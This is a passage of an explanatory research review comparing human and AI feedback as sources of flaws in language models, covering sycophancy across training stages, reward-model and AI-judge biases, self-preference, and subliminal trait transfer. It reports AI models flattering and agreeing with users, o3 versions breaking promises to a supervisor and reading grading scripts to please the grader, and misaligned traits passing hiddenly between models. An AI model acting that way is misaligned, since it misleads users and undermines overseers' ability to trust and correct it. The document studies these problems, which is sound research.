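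The finding matters for ordinary RLHF because the reward model is built on a pretrained language model, so pretraining influences the reward as well as the assistant's starting model. Even if people make every comparison, their judgments reach the assistant through a network that already has biases. This supports the amended difference-of-degree view, which holds that an AI teacher only repeats a kind of copying that human feedback already involves.

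### Agreement as a continuation of the text

Sycophancy may also begin in human text. People often state opinions among others who share them, so the next paragraph or forum comment often agrees. Suppose half of all passages come from like-minded groups, where agreement follows a stated opinion 90% of the time, and in the other half it follows 50% of the time. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart should predict agreement 70% of the time. That prediction is accurate and involves no attempt to please anyone, but an assistant that always gave the most probable answer would agree every time.

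*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in 2022 by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, reported results that seem to fit this account. In a typical prompt, a user called Alice introduces herself as a language researcher, says that her field is not on the wrong track, and asks whether the model thinks it is. Larger models agreed with the user much more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and even models with no RLHF agreed.

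People nevertheless often cite the study as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in one place that it showed RLHF increasing sycophancy, and in another that RLHF "does not reduce (and sometimes increases)" it. Their own experiments asked Google's PaLM models the same kind of question. Going from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user's opinion by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10.0%. They suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches that opinion.

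Training PaLM to follow instructions also raised its agreement with users' opinions, by 26.0% for the smallest model. This training used example answers and no human comparisons, so raters' choices can't explain the increase. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model never learned from the examples to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

OpenAI's models gave a different result. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of Anthropic's tests on them and found that base models, which have only been pretrained, agreed with the user barely more often than chance. The original davinci model agreed 53.7% of the time, and a commenter reported 56.7% for GPT-4's base model. Only some of the models with further training agreed clearly more often than chance.

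Perez suggested in the comments that the two analyses might have measured different things. Anthropic had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. The choice could matter a lot, since in the example above the first measure would give 100% and the second 70%. But neither using Anthropic's measure nor copying its prompt more exactly changed the results much. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic's model with "0 steps" of RLHF had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but seems to have dropped the idea after hearing what Perez had said about it.

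The remaining explanation is that the companies' models learned from different text. People agree more on some websites than on others, and a prompt can resemble either kind. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because some mixture of websites would explain almost any score. A better test would be to count how often agreement follows a stated opinion in a model's training text and compare that with the model's predictions. The account also does not easily explain very strong agreement. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a base model has almost no information about the "Assistant" in the prompt, so it has little basis for predicting with confidence that this character shares Alice's view.

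### Three kinds of giving way

Newer base models agree more than OpenAI's did. Yang and colleagues followed three open models through training and gave them three tests at each stage. The opinion test came from Perez and colleagues. In another test, a user argued against an answer the model had given, and the researchers recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The third measured flattery and similar behaviour in personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

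| Test | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the opinion test. The base models scored about 22 points above that and the finished models about 43, so about half of the excess was present before the models were trained to be assistants. Preference training added only about 3 points on average. OLMo 3 rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a later stage that used automatically checked rewards.

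The other two tests show why human text is too simple an explanation for sycophancy. Base models were the most likely to abandon correct answers, but flattery in personal advice rose by 31 points during the imitation stage. AI models can write the examples for that stage, so human text isn't necessarily responsible for the increase.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model can change its answer either because a suggestion affects it strongly or because it was never very sure. They therefore measured

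push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it,

where the lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. If a suggestion has a push of 1.5, a model with a lead of 1 will change its answer, while a model with a lead of 2 won't, although the suggestion moved both equally.

The researchers tested 13 versions of open models and found that claims in the prompt influenced every base model, and that a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. This order was the same after later training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work on another open model, OLMo 2, in which a suggested answer began to influence the model very early in pretraining, within the first few billion tokens. Much of this influence is sensible, since professors are usually more reliable than strangers. It becomes a fault when the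 model would have answered correctly without the suggestion.

Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When a user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with later training gave way more often than its base model. The base models tested by Yang and colleagues often abandoned correct answers, but users in that study also gave reasons and citations, while these users expressed only doubt. Base models may respond mainly to the claims in a text, while assistants also learn to give way to displeasure. This tendency may not come from raters' comparisons, because Yao and colleagues also found it in models trained by imitation but not on preferences.

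### How much is left for feedback to explain

The sceptic is right that models picked up human flaws before AI feedback was used to train them. GloVe, which was trained without human or AI feedback, associated some Americans' names with unpleasant words, and the early GPT-3 models repeated superstitions they had learned from text. But GloVe's bias also weakens the claim that human feedback is the main source of these flaws, as does Sharma and colleagues' finding that Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy when reinforcement learning began.

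The effects of text and feedback also combine, so dividing the blame between them can be misleading. The text largely determines how often a model agrees with users at the start, and feedback then raises or lowers that rate. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the same slight preference for agreement among raters has much less effect when the model rarely agrees initially.

Further training can sometimes reduce a flaw that comes from text. Wei and colleagues generated simple true and false claims and attached a random opinion from an imaginary user to each, so the opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true. A short round of training on these examples reduced agreement with the user on opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%. The larger models also stopped endorsing absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user did. The smallest model instead began to endorse them every time, perhaps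 because it lacked the knowledge to tell true claims from false ones.

### A teacher with the same sources

An AI teacher has usually learned from much the same web text as its student, so it is likely to share many of the student's associations and misconceptions. Suppose the student gives the false answer that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis in 70% of its responses, matching the rate in its training text, and an AI judge prefers that answer 70% of the time for the same reason. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the false answer's reward is about 0.85 points higher than the correct answer's. Training on that reward then raises the false answer's share from 70% to about 84% at strength 1, and to more than 99% at strength 5.

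Human raters who believed the myth equally often would have the same effect. When a mistake is common in human text, the difference-of-degree view reasonably predicts that people and AI judges will err in the same direction. The prediction is weaker for values, since Llama and Gemma have different leanings although both learned largely from public text. An AI judge may therefore add its model family's leanings to those it shares with people.

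A judge can also learn in later training that the arthritis story is false, and then correct a student that still repeats it. A rater who believes the story can't make that correction.

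## Whether AI judges repeat human biases or add their own

In several early tests, people liked assistants trained on AI judges' labels about as much as those trained on human labels. These tests are the main case for using AI judges, but they were designed to check whether AI labels could replace human ones, not whether the two kinds of judge had the same biases.

### What the early comparisons measured

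To test Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose the better reply at each step. At any given level of helpfulness, the models trained to be harmless using AI labels were clearly more harmless than those trained using human labels.

The human-taught models were at a disadvantage, though. The test's instructions penalised evasive replies, but the human raters hadn't been given that standard, and their labels had rewarded refusals. The human-taught models also started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, while the AI-taught ones started from a model already trained on the rewritten answers. An AI judge with good instructions evidently did better than human raters with worse ones, but the experiment didn't compare the two under the same instructions.

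At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained the same small model twice on the same pairs of responses, once with the original human labels and once with labels from a larger model in the same family, PaLM 2. People then ranked the models' outputs, without ties.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-taught model beats starting model | 71% | 63% |
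| Human-taught model beats starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI-taught model beats human-taught model | 50% | 52% |

In a third task, people rated 88% of the AI-taught model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-taught model and 64% for the starting model.

Two models can be equally popular and still have different flaws. The researchers noticed that the human-taught model sometimes invented plausible details in its summaries, such as the age of the person who wrote the post. The AI-taught model wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post hadn't asked that. But when people ranked 70 examples without knowing which model wrote each summary, the scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence didn't differ significantly. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference. Both models also wrote longer answers than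 the starting model, so replacing the human labels didn't remove that effect of training.

The AI labels matched the human ones 78% of the time on summaries. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement rate among human raters, but they had kept only the summaries on which the human rater was confident, which makes agreement easier. In dialogue, the best prompts reached only 69% agreement for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Yet people liked the helpful assistants trained on AI labels as much as those trained on human labels. Many of the disagreements may have been over pairs in which neither response was much better.

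The AI judges had one obvious bias. The order of the two responses affected their choices, especially in smaller models. To counter this, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Order affects people's choices too, so this bias is weak evidence that AI judges add a new kind of flaw.

In a 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still cite this study as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. A newer experiment compares the judges' biases directly.

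### The same altered answers for people and machines

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, making them longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more agreeable to the user, or vaguer. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove that feature. Because both versions in a pair were rewrites, side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them.

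For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. Four public reward models scored the same pairs, and the researchers asked three general assistants (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) which response in each pair was better.

The assistants chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points by chance, but that isn't enough to close the gap. The reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, if anything slightly less. Developers use both types of AI judge to train other models, but only the assistants showed this bias.

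The human figure of 50% could mean that people were indifferent to agreeableness or that they disagreed about it. The researchers measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. The average for these pairs was 74%. Random choices between the two versions would average 75%, though the comparison is rough because raters could also declare a tie. People had almost no shared view about which version was better, while the assistants strongly favored one. This supports the contrast between noisy humans and biased machines, at least for this feature.

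It is less clear that the assistants were wrong. The users in these pairs expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and GPT-4o had instructions to agree more without being "over the top". Being warmer about a matter of taste is a much smaller fault than endorsing a false claim. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's question, and the users themselves may like agreement more than the raters did. The prompt asked the assistants only for the better response and gave them no principle to apply, so an instruction to disregard flattery might have changed their choices.

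The assistants' preference could still have come from people. If raters slightly favour agreement and training amplifies this, an assistant may learn to treat agreeableness as a sign of quality and then reward it heavily when judging. AI judges would then be exaggerating a human bias, as the difference-of-degree view predicts. The preference could also have come from pretraining or earlier AI feedback, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

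### Preferences that change sign

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each exaggerated feature and a response being chosen. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so the reward models tended to choose responses with features that people slightly disliked.

This average seems to conflict with the difference-of-degree view, because no positive value of k can turn a dislike into a liking, but it combines several different patterns. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time, so neither group preferred it. The majority preference did reverse for length, where people chose the padded answer 33.7% of the time and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time.

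These figures measure preferences, but the dispute is about errors. If padding never improves an answer, a perfect judge would never choose the padded version. People then choose it about 34 percentage points too often and the reward models about 60 points too often, so the models make the same error nearly twice as often. If people's choices are instead correct by definition, the human error b_H is zero, and the reward models' extra 26 points are an error that people don't make. The reversal is compatible with either view, and deciding between them would require a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the raters.

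A difference of degree in error rate can still reverse the effect of collecting more judgments if it crosses 50%. If judges err independently, adding more people would make the padded answers lose more reliably, while adding more reward models like these would make them win more reliably. Occasional carelessness could explain why people chose the padded answer a third of the time, but random choices can't produce a majority for it.

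The human result also suggests that some apparent length bias in people is reasonable. Raters in the WebGPT dataset preferred longer answers 56% of the time, but those answers may have contained more useful information. In this experiment, GPT-4o lengthened answers under instructions to change nothing else, and people mostly rejected the longer versions. These raters may have been more careful than most, though, because they had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs in each study.

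### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the reward models' training data, the Skywork collection, for the source of the models' preferences. Most of the collection's labels came from AI models, according to the list of sources in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), but Bharadwaj and colleagues described them as human. If the labels had been human, the gap between people and the reward models would have shown how badly training can copy human judgment.

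| Part of the collection | Pairs | Source of the preference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People | 9% |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | GPT-4 labels and a fixed rule | 8% |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 | 10% |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, a reward model | 73% |

The original list gives "Human" as the source for WildGuardMix, which would raise the human share to 17%. The dataset's makers describe it differently. According to Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, people labelled the test set, but Skywork used the training set. There, GPT-4 labelled whether prompts and responses were harmful and whether each response was a refusal. People checked a sample of 500 and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of items, depending on the question. The Skywork team then applied a rule that a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and loses if it is harmless. People therefore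 didn't choose between the two responses, and the human share of the collection is about 9%. (The reward models in the experiment used a later version with about 77,000 pairs, which hardly changes this figure.)

The experiment therefore mainly compares people with reward models trained on AI-generated labels. This makes the mismatch more interesting as evidence about AI feedback, but the labels explain only part of it. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the labels favoured the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models could have learned their bias toward structure from these labels.

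The labels' correlations with length and vagueness were close to those for people's choices in the altered pairs, yet the reward models scored both features much more favourably than people did. This bias therefore probably formed in training or came from the language models they were built on, and either could also happen with human labels. However, ordinary training pairs differ in many ways at once, so this comparison might have missed a preference in the labels.

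A fair test would be to train one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then test both models on the altered answers. Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model but didn't test them this way. Bharadwaj and colleagues had the altered answers but no reward model trained only on human labels.

Further training reduced these preferences. The researchers added 1,500 examples that ranked a response with exaggerated length, jargon or vagueness below a better one. The reward models then chose the padded answer 45.2% of the time instead of 60.1%, the one with jargon about 23% instead of 47.5%, and the vague one 38.5% instead of about 61%. Scores on a general benchmark fell by only about 0.9%. The human judgments of vagueness are weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers judged those technical pairs themselves.

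### Rubrics that reward agreement

An AI judge can also reward a flaw because it is following its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose audit of human preference data found only modest preferences for agreement, also studied AI judges that follow written rubrics. They searched 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI models and selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

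The researchers then had Claude Opus write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric that prioritised its opposite.

The team used these rubrics to train a small Llama model by group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training signal for each answer is

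(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference count as much as a large one. The best of four answers gets a signal of about 1.73 whether the judge's scores are 7, 7, 7 and 7.2 or 2, 2, 2 and 9. A rubric that consistently gives agreeable answers a fraction of a point more can therefore have a considerable effect when the answers are otherwise similar.

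After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of the test messages, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%, so the emphasized rubrics added only about two points.

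The researchers had selected the values to produce this effect. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some of the gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment shows that a rubric for an attractive value can reward agreement, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident. It also used only one model and one training method.

A person writing guidelines for human raters could make the same mistake as Claude Opus. Anthropic did something similar when it asked its crowdworkers for the more harmless response and got refusals. Human raters might follow the supportiveness rubric just as closely, or they might decline to reward an answer they knew was false. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show which. With a written rubric, a developer can at least find and delete a phrase such as "even when the user is factually wrong".

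### Judges that favour their own writing

Self-preference is a better candidate for a flaw that human raters lack. An AI judge may favour its own answers, or those of a related model, over equally good answers from elsewhere. A model trained on its judgements would then learn to imitate the judge's style whether or not that style was better. Developers often have a model judge answers that include its own or a related model's. For one part of the Skywork collection, for example, GPT-4 labelled pairs drawn from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

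Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. Suppose model A, acting as judge, chooses its own answers over model B's 60% of the time. This could be fair. But if model B, acting as judge, chooses model A's answers in only 46% of the same pairs, answer quality can't explain the 14-point difference between the judges.

That difference could still arise because Judge A responds to familiar wording, or because it has a general preference, such as for lists, that affects both its writing and its judging. Researchers could have a third model reword all the answers. If the difference then disappeared, wording would be the likely cause.

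ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, may favor that model's answers. When the Skywork team used ArmoRM to select training data, it often scored answers by Llama 3 8B higher than answers by two models with about nine times as many parameters. The team assumed the larger models' answers were better. The team subtracted 0.1 from all of Llama 3 8B's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model, and kept only 42 pairs from Llama 3 8B.

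This looks like a judge favouring a closely related model. *Skywork-Reward* attributes it to a rating bias, probably because the larger models' answers differed from those ArmoRM had learned to score. But each Llama model had generated its own questions, so the smaller model's questions may have been easier to answer well. The example is suggestive, but it wasn't a controlled test of self-preference.

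Self-preference also matters less when one model writes all the answers being compared. In the Magpie sets, both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge's preference for that model couldn't decide the winner and could affect only which pairs the team kept. Lee and colleagues similarly used the same version of a model as both student and judge for helpful dialogue. People preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time, slightly more often than they had preferred the human-taught model to the starting model. The judge can still favour answers typical of its own writing, but any such preference didn't prevent the student from improving.

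People also tend to favour their own writing, and a teacher may mark an essay more generously if it sounds like the teacher's own. Human raters may be just as inclined to self-preference as AI judges, but in ordinary RLHF, models write nearly all the answers, so raters seldom have a chance to favour their own.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models can respond slightly to how typical an answer is of particular models, so even a model trained on human feedback could acquire a weak form of the same bias.

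### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

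The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false information about what the grader rewarded. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as articles and internal memos. According to one set, OpenAI's automated code grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while the company's leadership demanded honesty. According to the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while leadership demanded finishing tasks by any means. The documents never showed an AI model acting on this information, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

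Telling a model only about the grader's preference wouldn't have worked as well. A model that learns the grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an earlier version of the experiment, models drew this kind of conclusion. Setting the grader against another authority removes that explanation.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the work.

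| Version of o3 | Promises broken when documents say the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the documents about honesty, the documents about completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The late version was the more honest of the two when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only with those documents would have thought that training had improved it.

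The same change appeared in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. As training continued, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership, and fictional EU laws that served as a control. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. These results are averages over 14 sets of tasks, and the increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. In a separate test, training that had taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

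None of this shows that AI judges cause reward-seeking, because the grader in the documents was an automated code checker. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model can do well under almost any reward by working out what the grader scores highly. Their definition of a grader includes reward models, which may have been trained on human feedback. Cotra's story of the child who hires a sycophant describes much the same problem with a human in charge. If Højmark and colleagues are right, human feedback can also produce reward-seeking, and an AI judge would change only how much of it develops.

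The amount probably varies with the type of grader. A human rater often stands in for the user, so a model that learns to please raters will usually please users as well. Sycophancy may be the form reward-seeking takes when the grader is a person. An automated grader can reward something that no user wants, such as a particular test result, and it responds the same way every time. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading script and read it, which a model can't do with a human rater's opinions. An AI judge falls between the two, since it can respond to tone as a person does but can make millions of consistent judgments.

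These are only reasons for suspicion, because the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and the study had no comparable run based on human judgments. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange because people can't grade every answer during a long run. A reward model would have to do it for them, so the student would still be trained on a machine's grades.

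## Whether hidden transfer of traits requires an AI teacher

When a judge prefers agreement or padding, someone can detect the preference by comparing enough of its choices. In subliminal learning, however, the student acquires a trait that the data never mention. If only an AI teacher can pass on a trait this way, the difference-of-degree view is wrong about at least one route by which flaws reach a student.

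### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's steps.

The researchers first give a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to everything the model writes. In it, they tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. About 10,000 replies usually remain. Next, they train a student model to reproduce these replies, without giving it the system prompt. The student starts as the same model as the teacher.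 Finally, they ask the student what its favourite animal is, wording the question in 50 different ways.

The student often answers "cat". *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results, in which a student trained on 25,800 sequences gave that answer 87% of the time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that students can also pick up worse traits, including misaligned behaviour, from a teacher's unrelated output.

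The numbers can carry a signal because the system prompt slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes. Suppose 547 normally makes up 1.0% of the teacher's numbers, and the prompt about cats raises this to 1.2%. Nobody reading a few sequences would notice, but among 100,000 numbers, 547 would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, and chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 60. Like a systematic error, this shift becomes clearer with more data.

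Hu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, the system prompt that produced the teacher's replies predicts them better than any other. They also built a method that searches for a readable prompt to fit a set of sequences, and it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A person reading the data therefore can't see the trait, but the data contain enough information for a model to recover it.

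### Why a shared starting model helps

This explains how the teacher's numbers differ from ordinary ones, but not why learning to write 547 slightly more often should make a student prefer cats. Cloud and colleagues answered with a mathematical argument, simplified below.

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the model that teacher and student both start from. A little training gives the teacher its trait and moves its parameters by δ_T. For any input x, the teacher's output then changes by about J(x)δ_T, where J(x) records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If it minimizes the squared difference, the step is

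δ_S = η · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ_T,

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

δ_T · δ_S = η · average of ‖J(x)δ_T‖².

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small training step, copying the teacher's outputs will tend to give the student the trait too. The argument holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

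Cloud and colleagues also ran a small demonstration, which Feng and colleagues repeated. It uses a network for recognising handwritten digits, with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The researchers train a teacher on the ten digit outputs. They then train a student, which starts with the same parameters as the teacher did, to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits without having seen one.

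If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its outputs respond differently to parameter changes. The formula then no longer produces a square, and the student's step could point in any direction. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer generally failed between models that started from different parameters. Together, the proof and these failures suggested that hidden transfer requires the teacher and student to have a common starting point.

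This is the strongest evidence that human and AI teachers differ in kind. A human author shares no parameters with a language model, so if hidden transfer requires shared parameters, people can't pass on traits this way.

The proof is narrower than this conclusion. It covers one small training step and a teacher that acquired its trait through training. It doesn't strictly apply to the teacher that was told to love cats, because a system prompt doesn't change any parameters. The proof also shows that a shared starting model is enough for some transfer, not that transfer requires one. The only evidence for that requirement was the failed transfers, and an experiment can fail because the researchers chose the wrong settings or used too little data.

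### Transfer between unrelated models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that hidden transfer doesn't require the teacher and student models to be related. The researchers used small open models whose training histories they could control. Two models might start pretraining with the same random parameters but read the training text in a different order, or start with different parameters and read the text in the same order. The researchers trained teachers to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. Control students were trained on numbers written by models without the preference.

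The researchers tried many settings and counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains below are in percentage points, and the medians cover only those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
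| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

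When Pythia models differed in both initialization and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control. Chance would rarely have produced more than 586, so the effect is real, but it is usually tiny. The median gain among these runs was 0.8 points, about a fortieth of the gain between copies of the same model, and the other four-fifths of runs didn't beat every control. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general command of language. The OLMo students suffered hardly any such damage.

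"Same initialization" in the table means that two models began pretraining with the same random numbers. The proof has a stricter condition, that the teacher and student are the same model just before the teacher acquires its trait. Only the same-model pairs meet it. The results therefore don't contradict the proof, but they refute the claim that hidden transfer requires a shared starting point.

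Sharing a random initialization also matters less than the theory might suggest. Among the OLMo models, pairs that shared only their training text had slightly larger gains than pairs that shared only their initialization. Tang and colleagues also repeated the same-model experiment with versions of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions transferred little, even though the teachers almost always preferred the animal and the students started from the same parameters. Transfer rose sharply in later versions. A shared start is evidently not enough for a strong effect, which also depends on associations that models learn from text.

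Some of those associations may be simple. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model for Pythia, but only 5% to 36% for OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The relative importance of number frequency and order seems to vary between models.

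Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences, written by a Qwen teacher that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

It mattered much less whether the teacher and student came from the same model when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, the method that DeepSeek uses to merge its specialist models. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, with references to bears removed, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next word. The student picked up the teacher's fondness for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model passed on more of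 this fondness than a teacher made from the student's own model.

The signal was less well hidden here, however. The text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's next-word probabilities still included one for "bear", which was often unusually high. When the researchers removed animal names from the comparison, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and transfer from one size of Pythia to a larger one almost vanished. Distillation passes on traits that a reader of the text would miss, but it does so mostly through probabilities that reveal them directly, which human teachers don't supply.

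The kinship argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Related models transmit far more through number sequences than unrelated ones do, but the difference is now one of degree. This also reopens the question of whether people can transmit traits this way. When transfer seemed to require shared parameters, human authors were ruled out by definition. But if transfer between unrelated models depends on associations they both learned from human text, a person's writing might trigger the same associations. The effect would probably be small, because two language models have far more in common with each other than either has with a person.

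### The dispute over low-rank training

Nief and colleagues raised a different objection, which is that subliminal learning is a by-product of one cheap training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For each table of parameters W₀ the method uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries. At rank 8, the method trains only about 65,000 numbers in its place.

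Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all of a student's parameters, the effect disappeared. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, under a system prompt naming ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

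Feng and colleagues challenged this objection by showing that the experiment had used the same learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step, at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. If the objection were right, hidden transfer would reveal little about AI teachers, and developers could prevent it by training every parameter.

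They also found that transfer requires more data when every parameter is trained. With 25,800 sequences, a student trained this way named cats only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 different sequences, it also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of sequences many times didn't have the same effect. Tang and colleagues independently found transfer when training all the parameters of a Pythia model.

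The simple preferences in these experiments can therefore transfer without low-rank training, although it makes transfer easier. Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that a tightly constrained student can't memorise the individual sequences, so it learns a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as a preference for cats. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting model had a similar effect, even though developers often use them to prevent unwanted changes.

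More complicated traits may behave differently. In another of their experiments, a teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The researchers trained students on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences. Students with low-rank corrections learned the habit, but fully trained students didn't at any learning rate, although they matched the teacher's probabilities just as well. The experiment used only one teacher, and more data might have changed the result.

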